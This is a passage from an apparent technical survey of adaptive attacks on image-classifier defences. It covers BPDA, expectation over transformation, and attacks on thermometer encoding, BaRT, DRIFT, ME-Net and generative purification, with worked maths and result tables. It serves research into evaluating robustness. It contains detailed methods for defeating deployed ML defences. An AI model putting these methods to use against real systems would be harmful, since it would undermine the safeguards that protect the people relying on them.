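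Sometimes the attack consists only of computing this product. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) presents a defence against attackers who can change a limited number of pixels (the L0 distance) by any amount. Natural images consist mostly of a few strong wave patterns, so the defence alternates between estimating the clean image and estimating the corruption. It subtracts its current guess at the corruption from the input and keeps the k strongest wave patterns of what remains. Then it subtracts that cleaned image from the input and takes the t largest differences as its new guess. In one test, an attack cut accuracy from 87.8% to 0%, and the defence restored it to 85.7%.

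That attack ignored the defence. Bafna and colleagues also considered an attacker who reverse-engineers the defence, but they thought it unclear how this would work because they believed the defence was non-differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues found that every step was differentiable. For example, the step that keeps the largest values and zeroes the rest has a derivative of 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the others, except at ties. They rewrote the defence in a library that differentiates automatically and ran the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on the defence and classifier together, with no further changes. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

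The defence comes with a proof that the recovered image lies close to a compressed version of the original, whatever the attacker does within the budget. But the classifier can still mislabel a nearby image. Tramèr and colleagues doubted the defence for a simpler reason, which was that it claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, although changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit.

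They leave the reader to work out whether the defence would survive if it also rounded its output, which would destroy the gradient.

### Replacing the missing derivative

The output of a rounding function stays constant until the input crosses a threshold, then jumps. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so J_g is all zeros and the product is zero, however large the classifier's own gradient is. Guo and colleagues had this obstacle in mind when they recommended non-differentiable transformations.

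Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA to get around it. The attacker chooses a differentiable function h that resembles g and uses its Jacobian instead:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx J_h(x)^\top \, \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

Most transformation defences aim for g(x) ≈ x, which makes the identity function, h(x) = x, a natural choice. Its Jacobian leaves every vector unchanged, so the approximate gradient is simply the classifier's gradient at g(x). One step of PGD then goes as follows:

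1. Run the real transformation on the current image x to get u = g(x).
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at u.
3. Use that gradient to move x, not u, and project the result back into the budget.

Researchers who train networks with discrete parts had already used the same trick, under the name "straight-through estimator".

The substitute h replaces g only in the backward pass. If it also replaced g in the forward pass, the attack would optimise against f(h(x)) instead of the defended classifier, f(g(x)). If h were the identity, this would be the oblivious attack from the previous section. Using the real g in the forward pass also limits the harm from a poor substitute, because each step starts from the real defence's output even if the previous step went in a wrong direction. An error in the forward pass would give the attack a wrong target that later steps wouldn't correct. Athalye and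 colleagues found that substituting in both passes was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

The approximate steps are still less accurate than true gradient steps, so BPDA often needs more of them.

### Why the identity works for rounding

Guo and colleagues' 3-bit rounding moves every colour value to the nearest of eight levels, which are 1/7, or about 0.143, apart. Suppose the attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, about 0.0314. A value of 0.48 normally rounds to 0.429. Raising it by the full 0.0314 takes it to 0.511, past the rounding point at 0.5, so the output jumps by 0.143 to 0.571. A value of 0.44 also rounds to 0.429, but the same increase takes it only to 0.471, so the output does not change.

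As the previous section showed, about 22% of evenly spread values cross a rounding point at this budget, so the average shift still equals the attacker's change. The identity function therefore has the right slope on average. The true derivative is zero, but it describes only changes too small to cross a rounding point.

This is enough to defeat the defence in the earlier linear example for FGSM. There, the true class led by 1.5, and a budget of 8/255 raised the margin loss by 1.93. With 3-bit rounding before the classifier, about 675 of the 3,072 colour values jump, and each adds 0.143 × 0.02 to the loss, for a total that is again about 1.93. Chance variation in how many values jump would typically change this total by less than 0.1, so the label still flips.

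PGD with the identity pushes every value, but 78% of the pushes don't change the rounded output. With steps of 2/255, the value at 0.48 crosses its rounding point on the third step, and the first two steps leave the output unchanged. Under an L-infinity budget, the wasted pushes don't reduce how far other values can move, because each value has its own limit. Under an L2 budget, they use up distance that the attacker could have used on values near a rounding point, and the identity doesn't distinguish those values from the rest.

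Athalye and colleagues used identity BPDA against the rounding and JPEG defences. Against quilting and total variation minimisation, they combined BPDA with averaging over random draws, which the next section covers. Even against the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences, at the smallest budget in the original tests, every targeted attack succeeded and accuracy fell to 0%.

### Thermometer encoding

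The identity cannot approximate g when g changes the form of its input. One example is thermometer encoding, which Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) proposed to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It turns each colour value into a list of zeros and ones. With l levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

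Gradient descent cannot act directly on such lists, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack that searches over the discrete encodings, and they trained their networks on the examples it found. They reported that thermometer encoding raised accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST.

Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard steps with ramps on the backward pass:

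$$h_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1)$$

For 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding every entry up recovers the real encoding. (The paper rounds down, which must be a slip, because it would turn nearly every entry into zero.) The slope is 1 for each entry that is switched on and 0 for the rest, so the gradient for a colour value is the sum of the classifier's gradients over the entries that are on. This is a crude guide, since it ignores the next entry, which would switch on if the value rose. It was good enough, as these CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 0.031 show:

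| Network | Inventors' attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Even at half the budget, the network with encoding alone fell to 1% accuracy. The second network did worse than one given ordinary adversarial training without the encoding, which kept 47% in the same study. The second network had been trained on examples from the weaker attack, which did not prepare it for BPDA. Buckman and colleagues' own results contained a clue, because adversarial images made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full access left it at 80%.

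### Where the identity misleads

The two-pixel example from the previous section shows how the identity approximation can fail completely. There, g replaces both pixels with their average, and the margin loss is M = −1 + 9a − 3b, where a and b are changes of at most 0.2. The classifier's gradient is 9 for the first pixel and −3 for the second, so identity BPDA with sign steps raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. This leaves the average unchanged and M at −1. The true gradient through g is 3 for each pixel, so a sign step raises both and causes an error. Averaging has a useful derivative, which an attacker discards by using BPDA out of habit.

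Replacing only the part that has no derivative is therefore usually better. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for protecting photographs against use in deepfakes, does this for JPEG by treating only the rounding step as the identity. The gain is small in this case because JPEG's other encoding steps are nearly all linear and the decoder reverses them, so without the rounding they cancel out. The gradient is the same as when the whole of JPEG is treated as the identity, except for the effect of JPEG averaging colour, but not brightness, over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels.

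A closer approximation has to describe the rounding itself. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced it with

$$\mathrm{round}(v) + (v - \mathrm{round}(v))^3$$

where v is the strength of a wave pattern divided by its rounding step. This never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope is 3(v − round(v))², which is zero at whole numbers and 0.75 halfway between them. With a rounding step of 10, a pattern of strength 41 has a slope of 0.03 and one of strength 44 has a slope of 0.48. The identity gives both a slope of 1. The cubic thus steers the attack towards patterns that are close to jumping. The approximation is accurate enough that Shin and Song ran it forwards as well as backwards, and then tested the images on a real JPEG encoder.

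They used a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives accuracy under ten steps of iterated FGSM at only 1/255, with the classifier behind different levels of compression:

| Attack computed through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Classifier alone | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| JPEG at quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
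| All four versions | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |

Differentiating through compression at quality 25 made the attack far stronger against that setting, but the resulting images barely affected the classifier without compression. An evaluator who attacks one setting and tests another could easily mistake the attack's failure for robustness. Combining the gradients from all four versions produced images that worked moderately well in every setting. In targeted attacks at 7/255, the combined attack raised the success rate against quality 25 from 0.1% to 69.1%.

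A mismatch between g and the identity is not always what limits an attack. ME-Net deletes random pixels and fills in the image by a matrix method. Yang and colleagues, who proposed it, attacked it with identity BPDA because they reasoned that the output resembles the input. Tramèr and colleagues found that the output of the version they attacked was instead roughly the image with the pixels still missing. They then applied the identity only to the matrix step and differentiated through the deletion exactly, but this did slightly worse than using the identity throughout. Averaging over the random deletions had helped much more, cutting accuracy from 35% to 15%. Part of what remained was due to the classifier itself, whose accuracy they could not push below 10% even without the transformation.

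Some defences have no sensible substitute. One is the detector discussed earlier, which counts the PGD steps needed to change an image's label. Its inventors tested it with a four-part loss and applied BPDA to two of the parts. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that BPDA only suits functions that are already almost differentiable. Instead, they made a confident adversarial example with ordinary PGD, then searched along the line back to the original image for a point that passed the detector's checks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0% with no detections.

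### Training a network as the substitute

If no formula for h suggests itself, an attacker can train a neural network to imitate g. This sounds like the most powerful option, but it can be weaker than the identity. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested it on BaRT, a defence by Raff and colleagues that applies a random selection of image transformations in random order. Raff and colleagues had evaluated BaRT with trained substitutes. (Sitawarin and colleagues reserve the name BPDA for this variant, although the identity is BPDA too.)

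They rebuilt the defence for a ten-class subset of ImageNet and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255, changing only the source of the gradients:

| Gradients through the transformations | Full defence | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained networks for most | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for all | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| True gradients wherever they exist | 25.24% | 26.06% |

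In the last row, the attack on the full defence still used trained networks to imitate the transformations that have no derivative. Most of BaRT's apparent advantage in the original test arose because the attacker imitated functions that could have been differentiated exactly.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results. The networks were small, and each output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to 11 places away, so they could not learn to imitate a crop that moves content across a 224-pixel image. They were trained on unaltered images but, during the attack, received images that other transformations had already changed. Several substitutes were also applied in sequence, and one bad Jacobian can spoil the whole product. More generally, a network is trained to match the outputs of g, but the attack uses the network's slopes, and two functions with similar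 outputs can have very different slopes.

Unlike Guo and colleagues, Sitawarin and colleagues advise defenders to use only differentiable transformations, because defences built on them can be tested reliably and work better with adversarial training.

### Learned compression

Newer image compressors use neural networks to encode and decode. Their training balances file size against distortion, which is the distance between the output and the original, and sometimes against realism, which is how closely the outputs as a group resemble natural photographs. A compressor trained for realism generates detail it has not stored. If it discards the exact texture of some leaves, it fills in a plausible one.

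Räber and colleagues placed several compressors in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and attacked each one in different ways. Hyperprior and ELIC aim for low distortion, HiFiC for realism, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting. These are the accuracies on ImageNet at 8/255:

| Compressor | No attack | Classifier alone | Identity BPDA | Trained-network BPDA | Gradients through the compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
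| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 3.18% | 0.02% | 78.72% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 56.84% | 32.19% | 7.98% | 6.65% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 33.58% | 12.12% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 50.77% | 26.64% | 23.92% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 57.59% | 27.24% | 4.98% | 9.01% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 10.01% | 0.24% | 5.19% |

Hyperprior is differentiable, but its gradients were useless to the attack, which worked equally well when random numbers replaced them. Identity BPDA, which skips those gradients, broke the defence almost completely. Even when a transformation is differentiable, it makes sense to try both its real gradient and a substitute.

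The trained network looks much better here than it did against BaRT. It was a larger design that had seen noisy images during training, but its attack also ran for 100 steps, while the attacks using the identity and the compressor's own gradients ran for only ten. On a sample of 5,000 images, 100 steps with CRDR's own gradients reduced the high-realism version's accuracy to 8.86%, far below the 26.64% that the trained network reached with the same number of steps. After 400 steps, accuracy was 6.46% and still falling slowly.

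An attacker can also use an easier version of the defence as the substitute. Räber and colleagues attacked the high-realism CRDR with gradients from the same compressor at a lower realism setting, which reduced its ten-step accuracy from 23.92% to 21.18%. The method works far better on repeated JPEG compression, where the repetition hid the gradient but added almost no robustness. When the defence compressed each image 50 times, accuracy was 67.92% under an attack that computed its gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% under one that used a single round.

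Realism made CRDR harder to attack. After 400 steps at 4/255, the low-realism version had 7.68% accuracy and the high-realism version had 19.22%. Some of that gap exists before any attack because realistic outputs are easier to classify, but the high-realism version also kept more of its clean accuracy (31%, compared with 17%).

Räber and colleagues offer two reasons. Realistic outputs resemble the photographs that the classifier trained on, whereas compression artefacts make an image look less like them, and classifiers make more mistakes on unfamiliar images. The invented detail may also cover the perturbation, so the attacker has to find changes that survive both the compression and the added detail. The perturbations that PGD found against CRDR followed the edges of objects instead of spreading evenly over the image.

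They also considered whether realism just masks the gradient. The loss around attacked images varied about equally with low and high realism, with standard deviations of 0.334 and 0.316, so realism does not seem to add masking. Both figures are about six times the bare classifier's 0.054, which suggests that CRDR masks gradients to some extent at either setting. The low accuracy after 400 steps also suggests masking, and a better attack could probably lower it further.

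Realistic compression did not help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues placed the high-realism CRDR before 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, and accuracy fell for every model at every budget. At 8/255, the most accurate model fell from 51.10% to 46.04%. They suggest that the compressor may discard features that robust models depend on, or that these models may have adapted too closely to uncompressed images and PGD noise. They leave it to later work to determine which explanation is right.

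## Attacking random transformations

A random transformation varies each time it runs, for example in where it crops an image or which pixels it deletes. The attacker knows how the variations are generated but can't predict which one will occur, so a perturbation has to work for most of the possible outcomes. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws before each attack step.

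### Why one draw is unreliable

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel is +3 on half of the draws and −1 on the other half. The mean is +1, so raising the pixel increases the loss on average. PGD with an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient, and a single draw gives the right sign only half the time. Running the attack for longer doesn't help, because the pixel still moves up on about half of the steps and down on the rest.

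The mean of ten draws is positive if at least three of them are +3. The chance of this is

$$1 - \frac{1 + 10 + 45}{2^{10}} = 1 - \frac{56}{1024} \approx 94.5\%$$

Suppose the gradient at a pixel is equally likely to be 3 or −1 on each draw of the random transformation. If the attack takes ten sign steps with one draw each, the pixel ends up, on average, where it started. One step using the sign of the mean over ten draws needs as many gradients, but moves the pixel an average of 0.89 of a step in the right direction. The attack has to average the gradients before taking the sign because the sign discards their magnitudes.

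Some pixels need many more draws. If the two values were +3 and −2.8, the mean would be only 0.1, and the attacker would need about 840 draws to get the sign right five times in six. The error in the estimated mean shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

### Expectation over transformation

Write t for one draw from the distribution T of transformations, and L(t(x)) for the loss when the classifier receives t(x). EOT looks for the image within the budget that maximises the expected loss. An expectation is a weighted average, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

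$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[L(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[\nabla_x L(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

The attacker draws n transformations, computes the gradient through each, takes one step along the mean gradient, and then draws n new transformations. If the transformation has no useful derivative, the attacker uses BPDA to substitute one for each draw.

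Athalye and colleagues introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The randomness in that paper came from cameras and viewpoints rather than a defence. They made targeted examples from 1,000 ImageNet images and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. The classifier also labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in two.

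They found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. A random defence can therefore offer some real protection, because the attacker may need more of the perturbation budget even with a perfect gradient estimate.

### Random resizing and padding

In 2018, Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that randomly resizes an image and pads it with black. A 299 by 299 image becomes a square between 299 and 330 pixels wide, placed at random inside a 331 by 331 frame. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position.

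The defence's inventors tried attacking the classifier alone, with one fixed combination of transformations, and with a small fixed set of combinations. The strongest attack reduced an Inception v3 classifier's accuracy to 32.8% on images it had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed attacking a larger set of combinations as computationally impossible.

Athalye and colleagues ran that attack with EOT in their 2018 study and reduced the accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, with every targeted attack succeeding. They argue that the inventors' attack had overfitted to its fixed set of combinations. A perturbation optimised on a few combinations can exploit details peculiar to them. EOT draws new combinations at every step, so only changes that work across the whole distribution help the attack. It doesn't have to try all 12,528 combinations, because many differ by a shift of a single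 pixel and a modest sample probably represents the rest well.

Drawing new random transformations at every step can take a long time if the transformation is slow. In the earlier work on solid objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged across 40 views at each step but reused up to 80% of them from the previous step. This avoided most of the computation needed for new views while still letting the set change.

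### Guo and colleagues' five transformations

Two of Guo and colleagues' transformations have no useful derivative, one is random, and two are both. Athalye and colleagues matched the attack to the obstacle:

| Transformation | Random | No useful derivative | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Yes | No | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | No | Yes | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | No | Yes | BPDA with the identity |
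| Total variation minimisation | Yes | Yes | EOT and BPDA |
| Image quilting | Yes | Yes | EOT and BPDA |

To attack quilting with both methods, the attacker quilts the current image several times, computes an approximate gradient for each result, and averages the gradients.

In Guo and colleagues' own tests, the strongest of the five defences kept more than 60% accuracy at a perturbation size of 1% of the image's L2 norm. The attack reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same size. Guo and colleagues had considered it particularly important that the attacker could not see the random choices made at test time, but the attack worked without access to those choices because EOT needs only their distribution. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting might be more robust against an attacker who lacks full details of the quilting process.

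### Averaging losses, probabilities or logits

Some random defences classify several transformed copies of an image and combine the answers. Suppose there are two classes and three copies, with margins (the wrong logit minus the true one) of 8, −1 and −1. The system's answer depends on how it combines them:

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Right, by two to one |
| Mean probability | Wrong, since the wrong class averages 0.51 |
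| Mean logits | Wrong, since the average margin is 2 |

The attacker has a similar choice between averaging losses and averaging logits. The usual form of EOT computes the cross-entropy for each copy and averages the losses. With two classes, each copy's gradient is then weighted by the probability of the wrong class, which is almost 1 for the first copy and 0.27 for each of the others. About 65% of the total weight therefore goes to the first copy, which is already misclassified. Averaging the logits first and then taking the margin gives every copy the same weight.

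Sitawarin and colleagues compared three objectives on a random defence of their own, which averages probabilities over 20 copies. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and ten draws per step. The figures are accuracies under attack:

| The attack maximises | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the cross-entropy losses | 82.34% | 73.36% | 71.70% |
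| Cross-entropy of the mean probabilities | 82.37% | 71.05% | 65.06% |
| Margin of the mean logits | 80.67% | 66.11% | 58.26% |

The second objective matches the defence's rule, but the third gave a stronger attack. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to lower noise, because the third objective's gradients varied least from draw to draw. It also benefited more from extra draws. At 200 steps, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by about four points with the third objective but did not lower it with the first.

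The defence applies its transformations in a random order. Every attack except the one in the first row kept that order the same for all the draws within a step, which makes the gradient slightly biased but less noisy. In a separate test, fixing the order lowered accuracy under the usual form of EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%, so the table overstates how much the first row's objective weakened the attack. The comparison between the other two rows is fair because both attacks fixed the order.

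### Mixup Inference and the averaging of finished attacks

Mixup Inference (Pang et al., 2020) averages the classifier's logits over 15 blends of the input with other images. Each blend is 60% input and 40% an image drawn at random from those the classifier labels differently from the input. Blending shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to 4.8/255. Pang and colleagues also expected the shift towards a distant image to disrupt the remaining perturbation.

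Tramèr and colleagues examined the version of the defence built on the strongest network. Without the defence, this adversarially trained network kept 42.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. With the defence, the reported accuracy was 63.4% under an oblivious attack and about 57% under an adaptive one. For one adversarially trained network, the two attacks had given very similar results. This was a warning sign, because knowing the defence should help an attacker considerably.

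The original paper described the adaptive attack in two different ways, so Tramèr and colleagues checked the source code. The code ran PGD several times and averaged the finished adversarial examples, which makes the attack weak. If each run of PGD follows a single draw, half of the runs push the pixel with gradients of +3 and −1 to the top of its range and half push it to the bottom, so the average leaves it near its original value. Averaging the gradients before each step would have pushed it to the top.

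Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through all 15 blends together, with new images at every step. After 50 steps, accuracy was 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the network without the defence. They did not need to add EOT, presumably because the defence averages its logits over 15 draws, which averages the gradient too.

### ME-Net and the robustness of its classifier

ME-Net, the pixel-deleting defence from the previous section, fell from 35% to 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255 when Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each of 200 attack steps. Yang and colleagues had instead used many random restarts, which give the attack new starting points but don't reduce the noise in each gradient.

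A second version, which added adversarial training, fell from 50% to 32%. The same architecture reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak because it used BPDA without averaging.

Most of the first version's remaining 15% accuracy came from its classifier, which kept at least 10% even without the random step. This was surprising, because the classifier had never trained on adversarial examples, only on images with pixels deleted and filled in. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 3.5% at the same budget. Training on damaged images seems to have made the classifier somewhat robust, as Yang and colleagues had hoped. The random step at test time added only about five points to the measured accuracy, and a better attack might remove those too. The step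 also does some harm, because an unlucky choice of pixels can make the system mislabel an image it usually gets right.

### Counting success when outputs vary

A random system may label the same adversarial image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts. Suppose that a perturbation causes an error on 30% of runs, and the evaluator runs the system ten times:

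| An image counts as robust | Expected result |
|---|---|
| In proportion to its correct runs | 70% |
| Only if all ten runs are correct | 0.7¹⁰, or about 3% |
| If at least one run is correct | 1 − 0.3¹⁰, or more than 99.999% |

The attacker has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep submitting the same image and needs to succeed only once. The average better suits an attacker with a single attempt.

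The all-correct rule also penalises a system that occasionally mislabels clean images. If it mislabels a clean image on 5% of runs, it has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. The evaluator therefore has to measure clean accuracy by the same rule.

Athalye and colleagues tested random resizing and padding under the last rule in the table, the hardest for an attacker. Accuracy was still 0.0%, so each adversarial image fooled the classifier all ten times. The choice of rule mattered more for stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units inside the network. An attack that averaged gradients over ten draws, with perturbations of up to 0.031, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% by the ordinary count and just under 10% by the strict one.

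When an attack on a random defence stops at the first error, that error may be due to a lucky draw of the transformation. AutoAttack stops this way, which saves time against a deterministic classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues ran it with ten-draw EOT on their random defence, whose clean accuracy was 89.04%. Accuracy was 77.34% when they counted any error during the attack, but averaged 85.46% when they ran the defence again on the finished images, so many of the apparent successes had been lucky draws. The same problem arises when an attacker tries several perturbations and keeps the one that did best. Its success rate needs to be measured again on new draws.

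Combining predictions on many randomly transformed copies of an input makes a random defence more predictable, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A majority vote over 15 copies is wrong 5% of the time if a perturbation fools the classifier on 30% of individual copies, and 95% of the time if it fools the classifier on 70% of them.

### BaRT, a barrage of transformations

By 2018, EOT and BPDA could defeat individual random transformations. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed combining many weak ones, hoping that no single perturbation would work against so many possible combinations. Their defence, BaRT, has 25 transformations, including noise, colour changes, crops and compression. For each image, it picks up to ten and applies them in random order with random settings. NVIDIA's post on the work,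 *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, reports that attacks could defeat each of the 25 on its own.

Their attack used trained networks for BPDA and 40 draws per step for EOT, which Sitawarin (2022), in *Demystify Random Transform Defenses*, describes as the state of the art at the time. These are the ImageNet accuracies in the post:

| Model | Clean | Under attack |
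|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% |
| Inception v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, five transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, ten transformations | 65% | 36% |

With ten transformations, no targeted attack succeeded. Raff and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 24 times over earlier work, which is 36% divided by 1.5%. The ratio is large mainly because attacks almost completely broke the rival model. NVIDIA also counts the computation an attacker needs as an advantage of the defence, since the attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of its DGX machines.

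Sitawarin and colleagues had to rebuild BaRT because its inventors could not release the code or weights. Attacking their Imagenette version with true gradients wherever they existed cut its accuracy by more than half. Because they tested a rebuilt version, their figures are not directly comparable with the 36% on ImageNet.

They then tried to build the best defence of this type, to see whether BaRT had merely used poor settings. They chose from 33 transformations, replaced any non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and used an automatic search to tune the settings for accuracy under attack. The comparison of objectives above uses this defence.

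Their strongest attack on it made three changes besides fixing the order of the transformations:

- It maximised the margin of the mean logits.
- It gave more weight to gradients that travel through the network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. These gradients agreed better from draw to draw.
- It used six momentum terms that forget earlier steps at different rates. Momentum carries over information from earlier draws, so it acts as a further form of averaging.

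| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Usual form of EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Strongest attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On Imagenette, the momentum terms without the new objective reduced accuracy to 23%, and the first two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. The attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off. An evaluator who used only the usual form of EOT would have reported 70.79% accuracy for a defence with almost no robustness.

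On CIFAR-10, the defence kept real robustness against every attack they tried, but less than a network with ordinary adversarial training, which scored 45.30%. Combining the two raised the random defence to 41.30% on CIFAR-10 and only 8.68% on Imagenette, still below ordinary adversarial training, which scored 37.10% on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues had trained with 50 steps of their attack, too few to produce strong adversarial examples against such a noisy system.

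### DRIFT and diverging gradients

Averaging works because the gradients from different draws have something in common. Guesmi and Shafique trained the four filters of DRIFT, which picks one at random for each image, to reduce this. For two filters with loss gradients g₁ and g₂, their measure of agreement is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

$$\Gamma = \left(\frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}\right)^2$$

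Training penalises similar measures of agreement, which pushes the gradients towards right angles to one another. Guesmi and Shafique argue that an attacker who averages these gradients will get a noisy and incoherent signal. They also argue that DRIFT doesn't depend on hiding gradients, since its filters are differentiable.

Their adaptive tests used 40 steps at 4/255 on ImageNet. The figures are accuracies with the filters in place:

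| Classifier | Clean | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT | PGD with EOT and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.66% | 53.78% | 50.12% | 60.19% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.96% | 50.40% | 49.66% | 53.68% |
| DeiT-S | 82.42% | 48.15% | 47.97% | 57.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.48% | 56.74% | 54.90% | 64.17% |

Under attacks with both EOT and BPDA, JPEG compression fell to 0% on every classifier, and BaRT with five transformations kept at most 11.23%. Adding BPDA weakened the attack on DRIFT, as expected, because BPDA replaces true gradients with approximations. The paper's discussion cites the 60.19% as its example of adaptive robustness, but the 50.12% is a better guide.

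These attacks averaged only five draws per step. Guesmi and Shafique also tested more draws on ViT-B/16:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

Accuracy at 4/255 is 19 points lower with 20 draws than with 5, so the main results overstate DRIFT's robustness. Because there are only four equally likely filters, the attacker can skip random draws and compute the gradient through each filter once, then average the four to get the exact gradient of the expected loss. This takes fewer gradient computations than five random draws, which include all four filters only 23% of the time.

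A shared perturbation is still possible when the filters' gradients are perpendicular. If four mutually perpendicular gradients have equal length, a small step along their sum raises all four losses, each by half as much as a step of the same length aimed at that loss alone. If the loss is close to linear, using four such filters would therefore have about the same effect as halving the attacker's L2 budget. Guesmi and Shafique's theoretical result covers perturbations made for a single filter, not for all four.

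Halving the budget would not normally protect an ordinary ImageNet classifier, since Shin and Song reduced a ResNet-50 to 1.6% accuracy with a budget of only 1/255. The filters may help in some other way, but an attack that used the exact average and many more than 40 steps would probably lower the reported figures considerably. Guesmi and Shafique presented DRIFT at ICLR in 2026, and no independent test of it seems to have appeared.

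## Attacking purification by generative models

Purification is a transformation defence that uses a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new images like its training images. Such a model captures which images are likely. The idea is that an adversarial perturbation makes an image unlikely, so moving the image back towards likely ones should remove the perturbation. The classifier should then give the right label, because it learned from likely images. The purifier does not need to know the attack in advance.

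Purification works only if adversarial images are unlikely under the generative model and the likely images closest to them belong to the right class. It is hard to attack mainly because it is usually a long computation and often a random one. An attacker may need both BPDA and EOT, and even the two together may not be enough.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a model that predicts each colour value from the ones before it. PixelDefend goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a small distance of the original, which approximates a search for the most likely image near the input. With an ordinary classifier behind the purifier, Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 0.031. They dismissed an attack on the whole system because differentiating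 through every prediction would take a lot of computation and the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues avoided those gradients by using BPDA, which cut accuracy from 95% on clean images to 9%. Placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier added no robustness.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. It replaces the input with the closest image that G can produce:

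$$g(x) = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|$$

Finding z* takes many steps of gradient descent from several starting points, and the inventors' attack differentiated through all those steps. Even with no limit on the L2 distance, it fooled the weakest version of the defence on only 30% of images. An attack with no limit should always succeed, because it could replace the image with one from another class. The gradients were therefore probably useless.

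Athalye and colleagues avoided the inner search with a change of variables. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave the generator's own images unchanged, so the attacker can look for an adversarial example among them:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

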